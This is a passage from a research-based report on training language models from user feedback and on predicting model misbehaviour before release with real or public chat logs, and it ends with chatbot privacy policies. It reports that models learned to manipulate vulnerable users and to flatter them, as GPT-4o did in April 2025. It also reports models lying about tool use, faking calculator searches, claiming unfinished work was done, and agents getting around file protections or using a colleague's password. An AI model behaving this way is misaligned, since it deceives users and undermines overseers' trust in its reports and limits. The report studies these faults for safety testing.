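| Nothing (before training) | 6.1 / 3.1 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 / 6.0 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.4 / 5.8 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.9 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

Reading the complaints helped on MTBench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for the test, but hurt on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. The LMSYS conversations gave a similar result on WildBench, but on MTBench only Vicuna gained. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model rather than from the complaints.

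Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The training method makes this plausible. If the patient asks for a letter and then says "mention that I'm a veteran", the improved letter mentions it. The small model learns to produce that letter from the first request alone, which doesn't say she is a veteran, so it learns to add details nobody gave it.

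Many complaints apply only to the user who makes them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that shouldn't change the recipe other users get. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model pick out complaints that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and only 48% qualified.

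Don-Yehiya and colleagues still think complaints are more useful than Liu's results suggest, and that AI judges miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, such as deleting the part of a database command that limits it to inactive users. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback explaining the fix. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

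| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

For cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. On real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Otherwise it called a tie or chose the answer that still had the problem. Judges seem to miss the same errors models miss when they revise their own work, and changes of style seem to sway them.

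This is a serious problem for anyone who replaces users with an AI judge, because the judge may be weakest where a user would have helped most. But the evidence from real complaints is weaker than the evidence from planted errors. A model decided whether each complaint had been dealt with, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (0.24, where 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for planted errors). A model that has read a complaint also has an advantage when its answer is tested on whether it addresses that complaint. The researchers had models revise answers but did not train them on the results.

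Biased judges also don't fully explain Liu's results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, and complaints raised the scores on one. A judge might well miss improvements on WildBench because its requests are harder, but it is less clear that this could explain Mistral's 20-point loss.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much more a written comment helps than a thumbs-down. In a smaller test with planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of them without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

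### Why other experiments found larger gains

Jin and colleagues got better results from the same chat log. They had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrite its answers in response to users' follow-ups, and used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. They also gave it a short summary of each user's preferences. This avoids part of the problem with Liu's method, because a model given the summary "this user wants statistics" doesn't have to learn that everyone does.

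An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, based on what each user seemed to want. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of the time. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' follow-ups, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with them. So most of the gain came from the rewriting and training, and the follow-ups added about six points. On AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, which don't involve a particular user, the follow-ups added about one point or less.

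The method also relies on an ordinary reward model to filter the improvements users suggest. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that this model scored below the original, along with examples that looked low in quality for other reasons. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

The team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. Some complaints may therefore not fit the Llama replies they now follow.

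*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints more cautiously. It treats a reply that disappointed a real user as the rejected one and has the model being trained write the preferred one. This suits the available data, since users express dissatisfaction more than twice as often as satisfaction. After two rounds, Qwen2.5's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 55.1 to 58.3 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

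These gains on WildBench are compatible with Liu's losses because the two methods teach different things. Liu's models imitated answers that contained whatever the user had asked for later. DRIFT mainly teaches the model to move away from a bad answer. The model also sees the complaint while it writes the better answer, but leaving the complaint out made little difference.

That last result raises the question of how much the users contributed. The researchers also tried DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the replies. The larger model did slightly better than it had with real complaints (59.3 on WildBench), and the smaller one did slightly worse (50.3). The disappointing replies in the WildChat data came from ChatGPT in 2023, and the preferred ones came from a newer model. So DRIFT may partly work like the Olmo 3 pairs that Blank and colleagues studied, by teaching the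 difference between two models as well as between good and bad answers.

Training on replies that satisfied users worked less well. When the researchers used these as the preferred replies in a method called SPIN, the smaller model's WildBench score fell to 37.9. The drop may be due more to the age of those replies than to users' taste. Liu and colleagues also found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of them were attempts to get past the model's safety training, and users encouraged the model when it went along. A developer that rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some that complied with these attempts.

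*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that trains directly on users' follow-up messages and may reduce the noise from those that aren't feedback. If a user asks for a friendly email and then for 27 times 4, the second message produces almost no training signal, so the developer may not need to separate feedback from other messages first.

### Learning one person's preferences

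If many complaints are personal, a developer could use them to adapt the model to one person rather than retrain it for everybody. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without any training. As a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. UPSHIFT compares the hidden states for the first reply in a conversation with those for the reply after the user's corrections, then averages the differences over that user's conversations:

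$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_s^{\text{corrected}} - h_s^{\text{first}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of conversations and $h$ is the average hidden state over a reply. When the user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of $v$ to the model's hidden states. If the patient asked for a shorter letter on Monday and a shorter explanation on Thursday, the topics should mostly cancel out, leaving the wish for brevity.

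The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a person with a real public LinkedIn profile. Each simulated user held 60 conversations with the model. On new topics, a judge given the user's profile clearly preferred the adapted replies. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about four in five comparisons.

Some of this gain may not be specific to each user. Qwen3-8B lost only 32 to 72 points when it used another user's $v$, which suggests that the simulated users often wanted similar changes. The test shows that the method can recover preferences a language model generated from a job history, but no real people took part, and they may be less consistent.

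UPSHIFT requires access to the model's hidden states, so an operator can't use it through an ordinary text API. The researchers also warn that some users may prefer flattery or unjustified confidence, and that the method would give them what they prefer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI saw on a much larger scale how users' approval can affect a model. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

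The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the added reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

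A made-up example shows how a useful reward can do this. Suppose the patient's bill is correct. The main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above one that agrees she has been cheated, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight is 0.6, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher, and the model will learn to agree with her even if the thumbs reward is accurate for most other replies.

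Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour and ability, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of ratings it had been trained to earn.

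The best warning came from expert testers on staff, some of whom said that the model felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on their list of checks and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the metrics, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision.

Over the next two days OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

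OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, but Meta's team found that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from individual replies, and users who were flattered may come back too.

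The GPT-4o episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Meta's trial is clearer evidence that rewarding approval changes a model's personality, since only the weight on hearts differed. But the GPT-4o episode does show that a developer with excellent access to users can misread them, and that such access helps it recover quickly.

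### When a few users are easy to manipulate

Training on user feedback can also cause problems that are harder to notice than flattery that affects everybody. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings.

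This happened even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect only about two to involve vulnerable users. The average rating would also look fine, because the manipulated users were pleased.

The users were simulated and the researchers chose how vulnerable they were, so the study can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real products. But it does show why collecting more ratings may not help. If a lonely user gives a thumbs up to a chatbot that discourages him from calling his sister, the rating accurately records that he liked the response but doesn't measure whether it was good for him.

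### What a developer without users misses

The case for using real reactions is strongest when they reveal problems and requests that a developer hadn't thought of. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in two datasets of annotators' comparisons, although only slightly more than in one of them. They also found that training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount from ten. A developer that asks a small team to imagine what users want probably loses some of that variety.

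Much of this material is public. All the experiments with WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M used conversations that a developer with no users could also download. But that developer can't download people's reactions to its own current model. Liu and colleagues mention the lack of logs from newer models as a difficulty for their research. A complaint about ChatGPT in 2023 may show that people dislike vague answers, but it won't show that next month's model invents deadlines for disputing a bill.

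Developers may be able to buy some implicit feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked as they read a model's answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. That is a real improvement on a model that did little better than guessing, but a worker who knows about the webcam may not read the way a real user would, such as a patient worried about a bill. Many users would also object to an app that tracked their eyes.

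An advantage of having no users is that a developer isn't tempted to treat user approval as the goal. It has no heart reactions to maximise and no successful user trial to weigh against its testers' doubts. But its model can still become more sycophantic, as Ai2's Olmo 3 did.

On this evidence, users' complaints are more useful than their approval, provided that something else checks whether the proposed fix is an improvement. Missing thumbs ratings therefore matter less than they seem to, and less than missing the corrections users type. For example, after a bad letter a patient might write, "the hospital already told me that charge was a mistake", which neither an annotator nor an AI judge would have known.

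## Can public chat logs replace a developer's own traffic in safety testing?

Users' messages also help a developer predict, before a release, what a new model will get wrong and how often. Testers can write difficult prompts, but the results are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. A developer with its own app can test the new model on real conversations users had with the old one, while a developer without users can download a public chat log. OpenAI has tried both methods on the same models, so it is possible to estimate how much less accurate the predictions are with the public log.

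### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
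3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. OpenAI settles on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model grades the replies with it. The share of replies that misbehave is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the two rates.

Suppose the patient described her bill to ChatGPT, got a letter, and asked for a firmer one. The new model would receive all of that, including the old model's letter, and write its own firmer version. The test wouldn't include anything the patient said next.

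OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, its own employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API. So even with OpenAI's access, these forecasts don't cover operators' products, such as an insurer's app.

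Real conversations have the advantage that models rarely mistake them for tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied as AI agents did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the usual worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

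### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. It compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from its existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

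The gap is slightly exaggerated, because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were about extremism. Those tests had recorded no extremism failures for any model, so they couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. If small changes are also counted, they are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

The simulation didn't beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (8 of 11 categories) and worse where they didn't (3 of 9). These four categories show how much the results varied, in cases per 100,000 replies:

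| | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have badly missed the rise in lying about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly, but it would have been more accurate than the simulation on fabricated facts. A developer without users can't make even this simple forecast, because those rates also come from real traffic.

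The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

To find out why, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem OpenAI has since fixed.

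The simulation worked better for discovering calculator hacking than for predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's audit of the simulated replies would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the audit after the release, and the result concerns only one fairly common fault.

The evidence that the simulation predicts GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts depends on which forecasts are used. It is weak for the first set, which OpenAI registered on 6 March 2026, before the release (p = 0.13). OpenAI then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. The evidence from these is strong (p = 0.006), but it became borderline after OpenAI corrected two errors that had both favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that this last result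 shouldn't count as confirmation.

OpenAI evidently still finds the method useful. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method among the company's ways of studying how models behave in training and deployment.

### Swapping in WildChat

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations to predict how often models misbehave in real use. The researchers took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

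For the three most recent models, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about three. Across all five models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old and mostly very short. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

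WildChat also revealed a fault that didn't exist when people wrote the prompts. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking, misusing its browser when asked for a sum, about as often on WildChat as it had in ChatGPT. An old prompt, such as a request for a sum from 2023, can apparently expose a new fault if it gives the model an opportunity.

If a fault occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three might be 10 or 90. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but usually too imprecise to tell whether a new model is an improvement. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in disallowed content between one GPT-5 model and the next, and only four were larger than threefold.

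Comparing two models on the same prompts may cancel some of the error, because a prompt set that exaggerates a problem for one model may exaggerate it for the other. But the gain seems small. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. WildChat was more useful for ranking models of very different quality from several companies, and that ranking largely matched the one from audits using invented scenarios.

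WildChat may work less well for a developer with no users. It consists of old conversations with OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues don't know whether it predicts the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. OpenAI also ran the replies through the same safety systems as ChatGPT, so that the test matched the product. A developer whose model is going into an insurer's app may be unable to do this because it doesn't know what filters or instructions the insurer will add.

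### Why the published errors differ

OpenAI has published several figures for the average error, which are easy to confuse:

| Conversations replayed | Models | Kinds of misbehaviour | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | All | 1.75× |
| WildChat | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | All | 2.44× |
| WildChat | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Misalignment only | 2.5× |
| WildChat | The same three, plus GPT-5 and o3 | Misalignment only | 3.6× |

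The first three figures come from Williams and colleagues and the last from Sheahan and Carroll, who say their numbers differ because they included more models. "Misalignment" here means faults such as lying about tools, as opposed to disallowed content such as hate. The "roughly 3×" in Sheahan and Carroll's summary covers the same three models as the 2.44, so it is probably a looser statement of that figure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1.5× for ChatGPT traffic, but that is a median, so a few very bad forecasts have little effect on it.

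The best comparison for a developer choosing between the two sources is 1.75 against 2.44, because only the conversations differ between them. By that measure, the public log is somewhat less accurate but still worth using.

Errors rise somewhat when the grader can't read the model's private reasoning, from 2.5× to 3.1× with three models and from 3.6× to 4.0× with five. This is a problem for outside auditors, who usually can't see that reasoning. Even a developer without users can see its own model's reasoning.

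### Faults that involve tools

WildChat did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents:

- claiming to have finished work
- promising to work in the background
- making up facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- hiding uncertainty

The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few of the long tasks where such faults tend to occur.

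If the figure of 37 compares simple averages, forecasts for the six categories were wrong by a factor of at least 37 on average, because an error factor can't be smaller than 1. But 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, so a few very large misses would have to account for most of the difference. A developer therefore shouldn't expect every forecast about tools to be 37 times worse, but it can't tell in advance which ones will be. The test used ChatGPT traffic as its standard, and results for a full coding agent would probably be even worse.

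In a realistic test, a coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For its own coding agent, OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first the simulations were unconvincing. A judge asked to identify the real ending to a session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

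OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge now chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI had these resources because the 120,000 sessions came from its own employees, but someone who downloads a chat log gets only the text.

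### How many conversations does it take to find a rare fault?

If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ random conversations all avoid it is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of missing a rare fault, $(1-p)^n$, is very close to $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. A tester therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once if the sample is large enough that the fault should occur three times on average ($np = 3$).

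| Conversations tested | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06%, or 1 in about 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or 1 in about 33,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 330,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million |

A small operator might be willing to share a sample of 5,000 conversations. That sample would reveal common faults, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs 100 times a month in a product with a million monthly conversations.

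The grader also has to recognise the fault. If it detects only half of the cases, the tester needs twice as many conversations to find the same number. If it also wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, then in 100,000 conversations it would flag about 100 good replies along with the three real cases, and someone would have to tell them apart.

OpenAI allowed for this when it looked for new faults in GPT-5.4 by assuming that its audit would detect a new fault only if it occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten different new faults, it could expect to find faults with rates as low as about 0.003%. Someone who needs to see a fault only once can reach the same rate with a seventh of the data.

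Public logs are large enough for this kind of test. WildChat has about a million conversations, and a later release has more than three million. But the formula holds only if the sample resembles the conversations the model will have. If a model makes up legal deadlines only under the insurer's instructions, then $p$ is zero in WildChat, and testing on more of its conversations won't reveal the fault.

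Faults can also be too rare to show up reliably in anyone's traffic. A sample of a million conversations has slightly less than a 10% chance of including a disaster that happens once in 10 million. OpenAI therefore treats the simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests.

### What users reveal after the reply

Replaying conversations discards the users' reactions, which can help a developer find faults. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for those where the user's mood got worse, then consider whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. As with the simulation, OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

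Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with worsening moods would, so a worsening mood is a reason to look more closely but doesn't establish a fault.

The individual cases are more impressive. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. A grader that saw only the request and the macro might well have passed it, because the macro fit one possible meaning of the request.

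In another case, no single reply would have looked bad, but ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do. The user waited for hours, increasingly frustrated, until ChatGPT admitted this. ChatGPT also ended eight replies in a row with the same question instead of getting on with the task.

A public log can't provide evidence of how users react to a new model, because its users were reacting to older ones. A developer could simulate the next user message, but a simulated user doesn't bear the consequences of the model's mistakes, such as losing a spreadsheet.

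Tracking users' moods can miss faults that make people feel better, as GPT-4o's flattery presumably did for many users in April 2025. Some other faults turned up only by luck. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped write a message asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a romance scam. The judges picked out the conversation because the message described the sender's distress, which they took to be the user's own.

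The technique also works better when the judge is a better model. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. A developer that can keep conversations may therefore learn more from the same traffic as its models improve.

### Who contributes to public chat logs?

Public chat datasets differ in how clearly users consented to publication. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Users had to accept a data collection and sharing agreement, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their data. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) relied on the terms of use of their free website. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* from links to conversations that people had shared publicly. This is weaker consent, because someone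 who shares a link with friends may not expect the conversation to end up in a dataset.

| | Conversations | Collected | Main models or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | Vicuna-13B, a small open model (49%) |
| WildChat | About 1 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Mostly ChatGPT |

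Asking users for clear consent is fairer to them, but it probably changes what they say. A patient who has agreed twice to have her chats published might not type in her diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues later removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details from WildChat, but the dataset still lacks chats from anyone who left because of the agreement.

The contributors are unusual in other ways. WildChat's chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and people shared links to it on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues think most users probably had some connection to IT. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, including creative writing, and only 7% began with a request about coding.

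WildChat users also didn't need an account, and the researchers suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted to say things they would avoid elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content, and 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This helps safety testers by giving them many attempts to misuse a model, but it can distort estimates of how often a billing assistant will receive such requests.

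LMSYS-Chat-1M is probably further from ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues say most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. When they sorted a sample of messages into 20 topics, two contained many near-identical messages that may have come from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that hostile and explicit prompts tend to come early in them.

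Newer public chat logs aren't always better for safety testing. The expanded version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) notes that the public release leaves out toxic conversations, which reduces it from about 4.8 million conversations to 3.2 million. That removes much of what a safety tester would want. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in the number of conversations and users towards the end of the period, and left the later data out of its main figures.

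ShareChat has recent conversations from five products and keeps features such as citations and the reasoning that some products display. But people may be more likely to share a conversation that is funny, impressive or alarming than one about a routine letter. ShareChat also has few conversations from some developers' products. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a version with about 130,000 conversations had only 911 from Claude. By the same arithmetic as before, a fault would have to occur in at least about one in 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in those 911.

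### Logs of agents at work

WildChat is weakest on agents, so the most useful new logs may be from coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who installed a tool that publishes their sessions alongside their code. The sessions include about 2 million tool calls.

They also contain frequent reactions to recent models and a record of the outcome, both of which ordinary chat logs mostly lack. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, and only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version that the programmer saved. In contrast, the chat about the patient's letter doesn't include the hospital's decision.

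*SWE-chat* has its own biases. Its contributors are early adopters working on public projects, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. *AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub projects, and it links sessions to their outcomes. But nearly all of those sessions used one agent, GitHub's Copilot.

Consent varies here too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines opt-in SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 others found by searching GitHub for exported chat histories. The programmers had made those files public, but some may not have considered that they were publishing everything they had said to the agent along with their code.

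Replaying these sessions is difficult because the new model needs a working copy of the project. *SWE-Together* (2026) started with 11,260 real sessions and turned only 109 of them into tasks that a model could repeat and a program could check. The selection was deliberately strict, but a developer that starts with thousands of public sessions may still end up with a small test.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut a SWE-chat session partway through and have the model they are testing take over as the agent. One model plays the user and the tools, so they don't need to rebuild the project. They steer the session towards a situation in which the agent might overstep. For example, the agent's password fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file. They test three recent models on 100 sessions in each of three such situations,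 for 900 tests in total.

The continuations were realistic. In a check based on ten of the sessions, a judge compared continuations, the original sessions, and scenarios invented from scratch with other real sessions. It preferred the continuations 42% of the time, the originals 43%, and the invented scenarios 29%. The models also behaved differently in the tests. When an instruction file explicitly forbade the agent to get around file protections, Kimi K3 sometimes still did so, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped.

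These tests can't forecast how often an agent will take a colleague's password in real use, because Lim and Neo put the password in the tests themselves. A forecast would need sessions nobody steered and a check against real rates, like the check OpenAI did for WildChat. Williams and colleagues say public logs of agents would need their own validation, which only a company with real agent traffic can provide.

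## What do privacy rules and contracts let developers do with conversations?

Even a company with plenty of real traffic can't use all of it. For its simulations, OpenAI left out all API traffic and users who had opted out of training. Other large developers similarly train on conversations in their consumer apps unless the user objects, but train on conversations in their business products only if the customer agrees.

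### What consumers agree to

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of six US developers, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Offers a clear opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
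|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta AI | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The finding is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention training on chats. King and colleagues relied on a notice inside the Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. It's also unclear whether Google lets users opt out, because the researchers write in their summary that it does but elsewhere that it doesn't offer a clear way to do so. A "no" in the last column means that the developer eventually deletes ordinary chats, but all six developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

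Privacy policies describe what a company may do with chats, but not how many it uses for training. They are also hard to follow. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT filled at least six documents, and some people who would have opted out probably never learned that they could.

Anthropic was the last of the six to train on conversations by default. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new terms as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic may now train on conversations unless the user switches the setting off. Both descriptions are accurate, as existing users did have to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep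 using Claude.

If users allow training, Anthropic can keep their conversations for five years instead of 30 days. This applies only to new chats and old ones that users resume, and deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. heise's *Opt-out required* (2025) reports Anthropic's explanation that a model released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. That explains keeping conversations for two years better than keeping them for five, although the same conversations could help train several generations of models.

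Even when users refuse to let Anthropic train on their conversations, the company may use any that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses to enforce its rules, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Anthropic therefore allows itself to use more consumer conversations for misuse detection than for preference tuning.

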